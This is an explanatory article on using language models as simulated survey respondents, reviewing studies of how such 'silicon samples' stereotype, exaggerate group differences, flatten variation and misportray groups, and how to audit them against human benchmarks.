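# Auditing language models for stereotypes and response diversity before simulating a population

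## How language models stand in for groups of people

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how a text continues by training on a very large body of text. With suitable instructions, it can also answer a survey question as a particular kind of person might. Since about 2022, social scientists, market researchers and political campaigns have used this to get survey answers without surveying anyone. A *simulated respondent* is a language model prompted to answer a question as a described person or group member would. A *silicon sample* is a set of simulated respondents that replaces or supplements a human survey sample.

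Simulating survey respondents with a language model is attractive mostly because it is fast and cheap. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 to produce 60,360 sets of answers, thirty for each of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in a real survey. This cost about $604 when they asked the questions in small batches, and half that when they put all the questions in one prompt.

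### A persona prompt and its question

The *persona prompt* is the part of the prompt that describes whom the model is to answer as. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, wrote 14,000 of them, each from the recorded answers of one participant in the European Social Survey. Shortened and reworded, their printed example and its question run like this:

> Play the part of a consumer, a 47-year-old woman living in a town or small city in Poland. You have 14 years of schooling and do paid work. You live in a household of three, your income is enough to cope on, and your health is good. You rated how well each of these describes you: being creative (like me), having expensive things (a little like me), equal treatment for everyone (very much like me), caring for nature (like me), and keeping up traditions (somewhat like me). How worried are you about climate change?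 Answer with only one of these: not at all worried, not very worried, somewhat worried, very worried, extremely worried.

The original lists 21 personal values instead of five. It leaves out the participant's survey answers about climate change, so the model has to infer an answer from the rest. A short program converts the phrase the model returns into a number, and the next question starts a new session that carries nothing over from the last one.

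Many persona prompts give much less detail. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) described each American persona with seven facts: age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party. They also compared two ways of asking. A *single-answer prompt* requests one choice, as the Polish example does. The researcher repeats it over many personas and estimates each option's share as the fraction of personas that chose it. A *distribution prompt* requests a probability for every option, such as 5, 15, 45, 25 and 10 percent for the five degrees of worry.

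Both methods estimate the group's *response distribution*, the share of the group that gives each possible answer. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines the task as matching the model's estimate as closely as possible to the group's real distribution for each question. A distribution prompt can describe the whole group in a line or give a narrower profile. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) combines the two methods by requesting percentages from each persona and averaging them.

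Suppose that 60 of every 100 people with a certain profile favour a law. A model that has learned this tendency, and must give one answer, may answer "favour" for every persona with that profile, which makes the count 100 percent. If a distribution prompt asks for the share of people who would give each answer, the same model can return 60 and 40. Chen and colleagues found the distribution prompt closer to the human shares on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap, the distribution prompt scored between 0.011 and 0.023, while counted single answers scored between 0.056 and 0.090. However, a distribution prompt for a whole group yields no separate respondents, so nobody can check whether the people who favour one law also favour another.

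### Where the practice came from

The term "silicon sample" comes from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023). The researchers wrote personas in the first person, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", and had GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, continue the text. To simulate a vote, they had it complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability of each candidate's name.

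Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had many slants, one for each kind of person whose writing it was trained on, rather than the single slant critics usually described. They also argued that giving the model the right backstory could make it respond with the matching slant. They called this property *algorithmic fidelity*, the degree to which the relations between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in real sub-populations.

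Their sampling method dealt with a further difficulty, namely that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country. The researchers therefore took their backstories from participants in the American National Election Studies, a national survey of voters. In symbols, with V for a vote and B for a backstory,

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

If a model gives one kind of voter a 90 percent chance of voting for a candidate and another kind 10 percent, and the two make up 40 and 60 percent of the electorate, the candidate's estimated vote share is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42 percent. The mix of people, P(B), comes from the survey, while the model supplies P(V | B), how each kind of person votes. Reweighting the sample can't correct errors in P(V | B).

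GPT-3's estimates of how survey participants voted were good for their time. It estimated Mitt Romney's share of the two-party vote in 2012 at 39.1 percent, compared with the 40.4 percent that participants reported. Its estimates for Donald Trump were 43.2 percent in 2016, when participants reported 47.7, and 47.2 percent in 2020, when they reported 41.2. For individual participants, the candidate GPT-3 rated more likely matched the reported vote in 85 to 89 percent of cases. But the backstories included party identification, which probably explains much of this accuracy. The match was 97 percent among strong partisans. Among pure independents it was 59, 62 and 53 percent in the three elections, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

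Argyle and colleagues did not claim that a model could simulate a specific individual. They also said that researchers must first check the model's fidelity for the topic and groups they are studying, which later users have not always done.

### Who uses silicon samples in 2026

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, noted that few social scientists had adopted the method, though they thought it already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Interest has grown since. Lam and colleagues searched for preprints from January 2023 to mid-2026 and counted 75 that made substantive use of silicon sampling. In *Polling Without People*, part of a series on forecasting the 2026 US midterm elections, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) examined whether such samples can mimic the respondents of a pre-election poll. Some survey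 organisations avoid the method. The Pew Research Center does not use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). It has tested *digital twins*, simulated respondents that each copy one real person from earlier answers, and Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concluded that they were a poor guide to public opinion.

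Commercial research has moved faster. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the polling company YouGov bought Yabble, a New Zealand pioneer of synthetic responses, in 2024, and that its competitor Savanta now sells clients on-demand "Virtual Personas". Key also reports that Axios published a figure on Americans' trust in their doctors and nurses, which the start-up Aaru had generated from simulated people, without at first labelling it as simulated.

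Republican strategists also use Aaru to poll simulated voters about candidates and to test advertisements, while Democratic operatives have been slower to adopt AI, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). In Britain, Key reports, the company Prime Radiant is building a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest which topics canvassers should raise on each street. Claudio Novelli, a Yale researcher interviewed in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), thinks a party could use simulated focus groups for internal brainstorming but should not use them to decide whether to enter an alliance.

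### Three purposes that need different evidence

These users want different things from a silicon sample. A canvasser wants to know what a particular voter thinks. A newspaper reporting what "most people" think needs a group's overall opinion, and a company choosing which customers to advertise to needs to compare groups. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at another.

Suppose again that 60 of 100 people favour a law, and that nothing in their profiles distinguishes supporters from opponents. The best guess for each person is "favour", which is right for 60 people but puts the group's support at 100 percent. A model that assigns 60 "favour" and 40 "oppose" answers at random matches the group's support exactly, but predicts only about 52 individuals correctly (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52).

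Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six background facts. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34 percent would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4 percent did in the real survey. Yet it scored highest of the three on a standard measure of agreement with each individual's answer, about level with an ordinary statistical model using the same six facts. The measure can rise when predictions spread out more, even if the errors do not shrink. When the researchers rewrote the prompt in the style of a formal survey record, Claude's agreement with individuals rose on a question about federal oversight of vaccine safety, but its fit to the group's distribution got worse.

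Suchecki and Florès offer an explanation for why simulations often do better on groups than on individuals. A person's profile predicts part of their answers, but across the study's 15 questions it accounted for only about 19 percent of the variation in human answers. The models they tested, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, mostly reproduced the predictable part. Their answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with an estimate of the typical answer for the profile, compared with 0.44 for real people's answers. The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the actual people behind the personas. The parts of people's answers that the profile doesn't predict largely cancel in an average over many people, so omitting them does little harm to group estimates, but they are most of what one wants to know about a single person.

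On this account, the averages can still be wrong, because a model's typical answer may differ from the group's. Suchecki and Florès found that each model shifted its answers up or down in its own way.

### Variation within a group and between groups

Much of the auditing literature depends on the distinction between *within-group variation*, which is how much the members of one group differ from each other, and *between-group variation*, which is how far apart the groups' averages are. The table below shows ratings of worry about climate change, on a scale from 0 to 10, for ten invented people and three invented models.

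| Source of the answers | Group A | Group B | Average of A | Average of B | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 4, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Model K | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Model L | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 8, 9, 9, 9, 10 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Model M | 0, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Among the real people, group B is two points more worried than group A on average, but the groups overlap considerably, and the most worried member of A is more worried than three of the five members of B. Model K gets every average right but shows no variety within either group. It would be adequate for estimating the overall average but would badly mislead anyone looking for the unworried minority in group B. Model L also gets the overall average right, but it triples the gap between the groups and removes the overlap. Model M understates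 everyone's worry by two points, so its overall average is wrong but its comparison between the groups is right. A check of the overall average alone would pass K and L and reject M, the only model that preserves both the gap and the variety.

Real results partly resemble these patterns. Lam and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's averages for Singapore were moderately accurate but its opinions varied too little, roughly like model K. Chen and colleagues' results were closer to model L. The four models they tested exaggerated the gaps between groups two- to fourfold, and a team using them to find the group most inclined to some attitude would have picked the wrong one in 50 to 72 percent of cases.

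Suchecki and Florès are more optimistic about comparisons, and say synthetic respondents can be used to compare broad population segments, among other things. They gave their personas 31 attributes, including personal values, while Chen and colleagues used five or seven demographic and political ones, so the disagreement may come partly from the prompts. But a more detailed prompt may not solve the problem, because the attributes in the more detailed personas also affected the models' answers far more strongly than people's.

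### What an audit has to establish

Anyone planning to rely on such a simulation therefore first needs to decide what would show that the model's answers are evidence about the specific group and questions being studied. An *audit* here means a set of tests, with pass marks fixed in advance, that someone runs before relying on the simulation.

How accurately a model simulates people depends on the group and on the questions. GPT-3 did well on American voters as a whole but close to chance on independents. Lam and colleagues cite earlier work on Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. Chen and colleagues tested how well models predict individuals' answers. On American social attitudes, the best model only tied with a simple table of what people of each background usually answer. On values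 across 63 countries, every model scored 11 to 22 percentage points below the table.

Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, conclude from the mixed record that each new use needs its own validation. Since a proper human comparison can cost as much as the survey the simulation was meant to replace, they propose running cheap checks first. One tests whether a model's "average" opinion falls between the opinions it gives for the groups that make up the average. Another tests whether its answers stay stable when the developer updates the model.

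Researchers also check whether groups differ where one would expect them to and agree where one would not. In one study, models rated how harmful various claims might be to particular groups of people, once as a man and once as a woman. The researchers expected the ratings to differ by sex on claims about abortion but not on trivial claims such as "A circle is round". GPT-4 showed practically no difference on either. Ratings from a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 differed by 1.27 points on abortion, as expected, but also by 0.38 points on the trivial claims. None of the seven models and versions met both expectations. These models are now old, so the result is a poor guide to current ones, but the check needs no new survey and takes little time to repeat.

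## When a simulated answer is a stereotype

Most people would call it stereotyping if a model's rating of "A circle is round" changed with the persona's sex, which is irrelevant to the statement. Researchers use the word for at least four faults, and a test that detects one can miss another. A simulated respondent can express a false belief about its group, exaggerate a real difference between groups, or give an irrelevant trait as the reason for an opinion. A set of simulated respondents can also answer as though all members of a group were alike. These faults matter even if the model holds no beliefs, because anyone who uses its answers as evidence about a group will adopt whatever the answers imply.

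### Four faults with one name

False beliefs about a group can be flattering. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) had three older models, including GPT-4o-mini, write social media posts as people with disabilities such as blindness or autism, then compared them with real posts from disability forums on Reddit. The emotional words most typical of the models' posts, such as "journey" and "grateful", had mostly positive associations (81 percent), compared with 31 percent for those most typical of the forum posts, such as "pain" and "worse". This case is hard to judge because few readers would object to the cheerful posts and because the comparison is imperfect. People who post in a forum about depression may be having a worse time than others with the same diagnosis, so the models' error is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

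On survey questions, models usually get the direction of a group difference right. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a score of 84 percent for direction across 400 comparisons, where guessing would score about 50. However, the questions came from survey series used to train the system. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), models usually identified which of two groups was more in favour of resuming a construction project, provided the real groups differed by more than five points.

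A model exaggerates when it gets the direction right but makes the difference too large. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption as a typical Republican and as a typical Democrat. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans averaged 3.73 and real Democrats 4.15. The model's averages were 3.08 and 4.58, a gap about three and a half times as wide. Real Democrats exaggerated Republicans' views even more. Their guesses were off by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the chatbot's answers, and became more accurate after they talked to the chatbot for ten minutes. An exaggerated portrayal can therefore still teach people something, but to replace asking Republicans, it has to match what they say, not just be more accurate than Democrats' guesses.

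A simulated answer can give an irrelevant reason for an ordinary opinion. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, asked GPT-4 about immigration as a person with impaired vision. It answered that it might perceive the issue differently, "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". But most sighted Americans also know the border only from reports, so poor sight explains little about anyone's opinion of it. Another simulated answer said that the speaker could not read statistics, which reflects a false belief, since blind people read them with screen readers and braille. Many people with impaired vision may share the opinions that followed these remarks, in which case a multiple-choice question would not reveal the problem.

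The same trait would be a good reason for an opinion about pedestrian crossings. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, likewise accept that a persona may properly change an answer, because opinions on some topics differ greatly between groups. In their example of a failure, GPT-4 answered as a non-binary person on the topic of computers and electronics and wrote about identity, while the answers for an unspecified "person" kept to the topic. In doubtful cases, one can ask real members of the group the same question and count how many mention the trait. Reasoning questions need no such survey, because the correct answer is the same whoever gives it. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models with a persona often declined to answer such questions and cited supposed inadequacies of the persona's group.

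The fourth fault is treating all members of a group as alike, which Wang and colleagues call *flattening*. It may not be visible in any single answer. When they asked models what it is like to be non-binary in America, the models often described the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Some people do have that experience, but one human participant used both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who counts as non-binary. Flattening can also occur when a model doesn't exaggerate differences between groups. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o-mini generated profiles of people from various groups and made 499 of 500 men liberal, along with all 500 women, all 50 white people and all 50 Black people. The profiles leave out nearly all the conservatives in each group.

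### The kernel-of-truth account

*Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) describes three existing views of what a stereotype is. One economic tradition treats it as a rational inference from group averages, and a sociological one treats it as a false and derogatory generalisation that reflects prejudice. Social psychologists more often see it as a simplified picture of real differences, one that contains a "kernel of truth" but may exaggerate it. Bordalo and colleagues, who are economists, adopt the social psychologists' view and give a formula for the exaggeration.

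They start from an idea of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. When people think of a group, what comes to mind first is whatever is more common in that group than in others, even if it is rare in both. People think of Floridians as elderly because Florida has relatively more people over 65 than the rest of the United States, although only about 17 percent of Floridians are that old. In one version of the model, the believed share of type t in group G is proportional to

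p(t | G) × [p(t | G) / p(t | not G)]^θ

Here p(t | G) is the real share of group G that is of type t, and p(t | not G) is the share in the comparison group. The exponent θ (theta), which is zero or more, sets how strongly distinctiveness distorts the belief. At θ = 0, the belief is accurate.

Suppose that 30 percent of a group have some trait, compared with 20 percent of other people, and that θ = 2. The trait gets a weight of 0.30 × (0.30/0.20)² = 0.675, and its absence gets 0.70 × (0.70/0.80)² ≈ 0.536. Dividing the first weight by the sum of the two gives a believed share of about 56 percent. The same calculation for the other people gives a believed share of about 8 percent. The real gap between the groups is 10 points, but the believed gap is about 48.

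The table below keeps the group as it is and changes only the people with whom it is compared.

| Share of comparison group with the trait | Real share of the group | Believed share, θ = 1 | Believed share, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 42% | 56% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 30% | 22% | 15% |

Bordalo and colleagues tested this dependence on the comparison group in a laboratory. They showed participants a collection of everyday objects beside a second collection, then changed only the second. Participants' estimates for the first collection shifted towards whatever distinguished it from the new second collection. If language models work the same way, mentioning Democrats in a persona prompt could change a simulated Republican's answers, and an auditor could easily check whether it does.

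The account also predicts that stereotypes will be fairly accurate when the most common type differs between two groups, as with hair colour in Sweden and in the rest of Europe. The type that distinguishes a group is then also likely within it. The worst errors arise when two groups are similar overall and differ mainly in something rare, as with age in Florida.

The formula covers only some of what people call stereotyping. When two groups have the same distribution, as in the table's middle row, the formula predicts accurate beliefs, so it can't explain why GPT-4o-mini made nearly everyone liberal. It also doesn't cover irrelevant reasons or beliefs that have no basis in fact.

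### Testing the account on language models

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, applied the account to six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 72B. They used ten questions from the American National Election Studies, on topics such as abortion and defence spending, and a questionnaire about moral values that 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats had filled in. For the election questions, the real figures were the positions Republicans and Democrats had given for themselves. The models and other human participants had to say where each party stood.

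The main measure, γ (gamma), comes from this equation:

estimate for Republicans = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

A γ of 0 means no exaggeration, and a γ of 1 means Republicans are placed beyond their real average by the full gap between the two parties. For example, on a health insurance scale from 1 (a government plan) to 7 (private insurance), Republicans averaged 4.9 and Democrats 3.1. GPT-3.5 placed the Republican Party at 6.9, 2.0 points above the Republican average. Dividing this by the party gap of 1.8 gives a γ of about 1.1. The human participants placed the party at 5.13, which gives a γ of about 0.13.

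Averaged over the ten election questions, γ ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 8B to 1.66 for GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, compared with 0.44 for people. On the moral questionnaire it was lower, between −0.33 and 0.90, and there were no human estimates for comparison. γ becomes very large when the real gap is small, which can distort these averages. On women's rights, the parties were only 0.27 points apart, and people's γ was above 3. Without this question, the human average falls to about 0.13 and GPT-4's rises from 0.89 to about 1.0, so the finding that models exaggerate more than people doesn't depend on that question.

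The results also gave some support to the theory's prediction about rare but distinctive answers. On defence spending, the most common Republican answer was 4, but the answer that most distinguished Republicans from Democrats was 6. On the general liberal–conservative scale, 6 was both the most common answer and the most distinctive. All four models for which Jeoung and colleagues compared these two questions placed the Republican Party further to the right of its real average on defence than on the general scale. But two questions are too few to establish a pattern, and the study's broader measure of this tendency varied greatly from question to question.

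Two features of the comparison probably inflate the estimates. A party's official position can be more extreme than the average view of its supporters, so a model can place the party correctly and still seem to exaggerate. The survey data also come from a cumulative file going back to 1948, with almost 40,000 answers to one question, while the prompts ask where the parties stand now. If the parties have moved apart over that time, some of the apparent exaggeration is real change. People answering the same question had much lower scores, which suggests that these problems don't explain all of the exaggeration. But the prompts didn't ask any model to answer as an individual Republican, so the results are only indirect evidence about simulated respondents.

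Jeoung and colleagues also tried three remedies that had helped people avoid this kind of error. They explained the tendency to the model in the prompt, asked it to give reasons, or showed it its first answer with the explanation and asked it to revise. They measured the effect with κ (kappa), which is high when the model relies on a distinctive answer that few party members choose. To calculate κ, they took the answer that most sets a party apart in the model's replies and divided the model's ratio between the parties for that answer by the share of real party members who give it. On the election questions, GPT-4's κ fell from 115 to between 25 and 33, and the researchers concluded that such prompts can partly reduce stereotyping. The prompts did little for Qwen2.5, and two of the three made Llama 3 8B slightly worse.

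The large reductions may not be real, because κ also depends on how many times the researchers run a prompt. They add one to every count to avoid dividing by zero. If a model gives one answer for Republicans in all twenty runs and never gives it for Democrats, the ratio is 21. With only five runs, it is 6. On the liberal–conservative question, 37 percent of real Republicans chose answer 6. Dividing the two ratios by 0.37 gives about 57 and 16, which are GPT-4's scores before and after two of the remedies. So GPT-4 probably gave the same answer throughout, and the score fell because there were fewer runs. Several other reductions fit this explanation equally well, which leaves little evidence that the remedies work.

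### Exaggeration needs a human benchmark

Under the kernel-of-truth account, an audit cannot identify a stereotype from the simulated answers alone. If 56 percent of a group's simulated members have some trait, that share could exaggerate a real 30 percent, as in the worked example, or match a real 56 percent. A single answer cannot be an exaggeration. A simulated Republican who wants all health insurance to be private resembles some real Republicans, and the model goes wrong only if it produces too many of them.

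Asking a second model doesn't solve the problem. Huang and Lee found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini erred in opposite directions on the same question about vaccine safety. Someone who saw only the models' answers could tell that they disagreed, but not which was too pessimistic about the public, or whether both were.

The benchmark therefore has to be a survey of the group's own members, and it should include the same question the simulated respondents will answer. It should also be recent, for the same reason that the election data are doubtful. With such a survey, an auditor can first check whether the group differs from others in the direction the model implies, and then whether the difference is as large as the model implies. General knowledge about stereotypes is a poor substitute. Bordalo and colleagues report that many studies have found people's beliefs about race and gender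 to be roughly accurate, while beliefs about age and politics are more often exaggerated.

### Accurate but demeaning answers

One objection is that some answers are demeaning regardless of what a survey shows. Suppose that a third of people with impaired vision mentioned their sight when discussing immigration, and that a model reproduced this exactly. The simulated answers might still reduce people to an impairment. Wang and colleagues connect such simulations to a long history of others speaking for disabled people, and warn that prompting by identity can make differences between groups seem innate. Cheng and colleagues add that one-dimensional portrayals are harmful even when they are not negative.

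Accuracy does not make an answer acceptable, but this objection is no reason to drop the comparison with real people, because judging answers by their tone would produce other errors. A reviewer who removed everything demeaning would keep the cheerful posts that Bombieri and colleagues collected from the models, and might delete complaints about pain or unemployment like those disabled people wrote themselves. The cheerful posts aren't harmless either. Critics use the term "inspiration porn" for portrayals of disabled people that serve mainly to motivate everyone else, and an outsider may see nothing wrong with them. Members of the group are better placed to judge, so this test also needs evidence from them.

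The strength of the objection depends on how the simulated answers are used. A company that publishes invented quotations from disabled customers can demean people even if its percentages are correct. If it uses only the percentages, and only internally, no one reads the offensive wording, but people can still object that a machine is speaking for those who could speak for themselves.

### Why classic bias benchmarks do not settle the matter

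Developers have long tested language models for social bias, and a good score may seem to show that a model is fit to simulate a group. Two widely used benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, consist largely of paired sentences, one fitting a stereotype and the other contradicting it. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. According to *DebiasRAG* (2026), a model counts as less biased the closer its score is to 50.

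The ideal model on such a test has no preference, whereas a simulation should reproduce real differences. A model that gave Republicans and Democrats the same view of health insurance would show no preference but would miss a real gap of 1.8 points. A score of 50 can also hide large errors, because a model could get it by strongly favouring the stereotype in half of the pairs and strongly opposing it in the other half.

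*Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025) describes BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA, in which each question offers a stereotyped answer, an answer that reverses the stereotype, and "unknown". An item might mention a grandfather and his grandson in a phone shop and ask which of them needed help. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is "unknown". BBQ thus rewards a model for not guessing about a person based on their group, but a model simulating a survey has to make such guesses, and in the right proportions.

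The paired benchmarks have problems even as measures of stereotyping. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues examined four benchmarks of contrasting sentences and found a range of flaws that threaten their validity. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of synthetic survey respondents, describes StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ as measuring how models react to demographic cues in artificial texts.

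A bad score can still be a reason to read a model's answers about a group more closely, but a better score may not mean a better simulation. Bombieri and colleagues suspect that attempts to remove negative bias can lead to unrealistically positive portrayals. If so, a developer could improve a model's bias score while making its simulated disabled people less like real ones.

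## Comparing free-text answers with what group members write

Wang and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) tested how closely simulated people resemble real ones by putting the same questions to four language models and to 3,200 people in the United States who belong to the groups concerned. They compared written answers, which include people's reasons but are much harder to score than multiple-choice ones.

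For each group, the researchers collected answers from insiders, who belong to the group and answered as themselves, and from outsiders, who answered as they imagined a member would. They then compared the model's answers with both sets. *Misportrayal* means that the model's answers resemble the outsiders' answers more than the insiders'.

One reason to expect misportrayal is that online text is rarely labeled with its author's race, gender or disability. When a text does mention a group, as in "the Asian person", the author may well be an outsider. A model asked to answer as an Asian person may therefore draw on what outsiders have written about Asian people.

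### Groups, questions and models

The study covers 16 identities in five sets: race (Black, White, Asian), gender (woman, man, non-binary), race combined with gender (Black and White women and men), age (baby boomer, millennial, Generation Z) and disability (impaired vision, attention deficit disorder, no disability). For each identity, 100 insiders and 100 outsiders wrote answers for $12 an hour through Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each model also gave 100 answers per question for each identity, after being instructed to speak from the perspective of, for example, a Black woman living in America.

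One of the nine questions asked about the identity itself, for example what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Two asked for political opinions, on the topics where a 2022 survey showed the strongest link between opinion and that set of identities. Three were judgement tasks that only the race and gender groups received. The race groups explained whether a message was offensive, and the gender groups reworded complaints positively. The researchers put the last three only to the models, to see which personas produce the widest range of answers.

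The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B, all from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use today.

### Measuring which answers are nearer

Wang and colleagues first removed words such as "woman" and "Black person", so that answers would not match just because they named the same group. They then measured distance in six ways.

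Two of the measures are based on word overlap. They list the single words and pairs of neighbouring words in two texts, then divide the number of items the texts share by the number that appear in either. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the *Jaccard distance*, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The table compares an invented model answer, "people ignore my pronouns", with three other invented answers.

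| Human answer | Items shared | Items in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "strangers ignore my pronouns" | 5 | 9 | 0.44 |
| "people ask about my pronouns" | 4 | 12 | 0.67 |
| "people never ignore my pronouns" | 6 | 10 | 0.40 |

The nearest answer is the one that contradicts the model's, because the measure counts words without regard to what they mean together.

Two more measures use *embeddings*. A program called Sentence-BERT turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the *cosine distance* between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their arrows. With only two numbers per text, a model's answer might be (0.6, 0.8), an insider's (1, 0) and an outsider's (0, 1). The cosine between the model's answer and the insider's is 0.6, so their distance is 0.4. The cosine with the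 outsider's answer is 0.8, so that distance is 0.2.

For both kinds of distance, the researchers calculated the average distance to all the human answers in a set and the distance to the closest one. These measures can disagree. Suppose three insiders rate the difficulty of their lives at 1, 3 and 5, three outsiders all guess 4, and the model answers 3. The model matches the insiders' average exactly, but its average distance is 1.33 from the insiders and only 1 from the outsiders, because the insiders' answers are more spread out. The distance to the closest answer is 0 for insiders and 1 for outsiders, but this measure has the opposite bias, favouring the more varied set. A result is therefore more convincing if it holds on both measures.

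The last two measures use ratings from 1 to 5. Participants rated their own answers, for instance on how hard the answers made life sound, and GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers. One measure compares the average ratings, and the other compares their distributions.

### Which groups the models misportrayed

Applying six measures to four models gives 24 comparisons per group on the identity question. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result per group, although the comparisons overlap and so aren't independent.

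The two political questions give 48 comparisons per group. The models' answers were again closer to the outsiders' answers in more than half of these for non-binary people (32) and people with impaired vision (27), and also for Generation Z (27) and women (26). For White people, they were closer in only 15. The judgement tasks showed no misportrayal, because people's and models' answers to them hardly varied with identity.

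Wang and colleagues suggest that the models misportray groups whose identity outsiders mention more often than members do. White Americans seldom remark on being White, while other people often discuss non-binary people and blind people. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't count how often members and outsiders write about each group.

In the ratings, outsiders overstated how hard life is for members of the racial groups, and the models overstated it even more. GPT-4 did so more for White men and women than for Black men and women. So the models did not just repeat outsiders' views, and an answer can be nearer to outsiders' answers than to members' because it errs further in the same direction.

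### How far the comparison can be trusted

The insiders were people who take paid studies online, and they may not represent their groups. Of the 100 non-binary insiders, 81 were under 35 and 80 were White. "Impaired vision" included blindness, low vision and colour-blindness, and the study doesn't report how many participants had each. GPT-4 mentioned not seeing the images of crowds at the border, but a colour-blind insider can see those images and has little reason to mention eyesight. Some of the measured misportrayal may therefore come from the model answering as a blind person when many insiders were not blind.

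The outsiders also differ from group to group. Those who answered as a Black person were mostly White (84 of 100), while about half of those who answered as a White person were Black (48). Outsiders' answers therefore depend on which outsiders a researcher recruits.

Some participants probably used a language model themselves. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers and judged how many in each looked machine-written:

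| Group | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0 | 8 |
| Non-binary person | 2 | 6 |
| Man | 5 | 0 |
| Millennial | 7 | 4 |

The study found misportrayal of women and non-binary people, the two groups for which more outsiders than insiders seem to have used a model to write their answers. A few such answers could strongly affect the closest-answer measures, because one model's text is likely to resemble another's. But they can't explain the whole result. Only two of the six measures use the closest answer, so at least 8 of the 16 comparisons for non-binary people use other measures, and a few answers in a hundred change an average only slightly.

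Embeddings capture style as well as opinion. Wang and colleagues noticed that many human answers to the identity question were full of emotion and personal anecdotes. If outsiders write in more general terms because they lack such experiences, their answers will resemble a model's smooth prose even where the opinions differ. The measures based on ratings avoid this problem but reduce each answer to one number.

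Outsiders are sometimes right about a group, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. When the researchers compared the two human sets directly, many of the differences were not statistically significant. If insiders and outsiders give similar answers, it hardly matters which of them a model resembles. A statistically significant difference can also be tiny, such as between distances of 0.30 and 0.31. To help interpret the distances, an auditor can split the insiders' answers into two random halves and measure the distance between them. A faithful simulation would be about that far from the insiders' answers.

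For some questions, a simulation should reproduce outsiders' mistaken views of a group. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) aims to make simulated partisans match what real partisans say about their own group and the other, so a good simulated Democrat would have to share real Democrats' misconceptions about Republicans.

### Flattening, names and temperature

The evidence for flattening is more consistent. For every group, all four models gave less varied answers than the insiders did on nearly every measure. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five possible ratings across 100 answers.

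Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to training that rewards models for giving likely text a high probability. That explanation is doubtful, because the usual training score is best when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 60 of 100 writers favour a law, a model that gives "favour" a probability of 0.6 has an average error of 0.67 on this score, while one that gives it 0.99 has an error of 1.85. Such training should therefore preserve variety. The later training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant is a likelier cause, and Wang and colleagues also suspect it in the GPT models.

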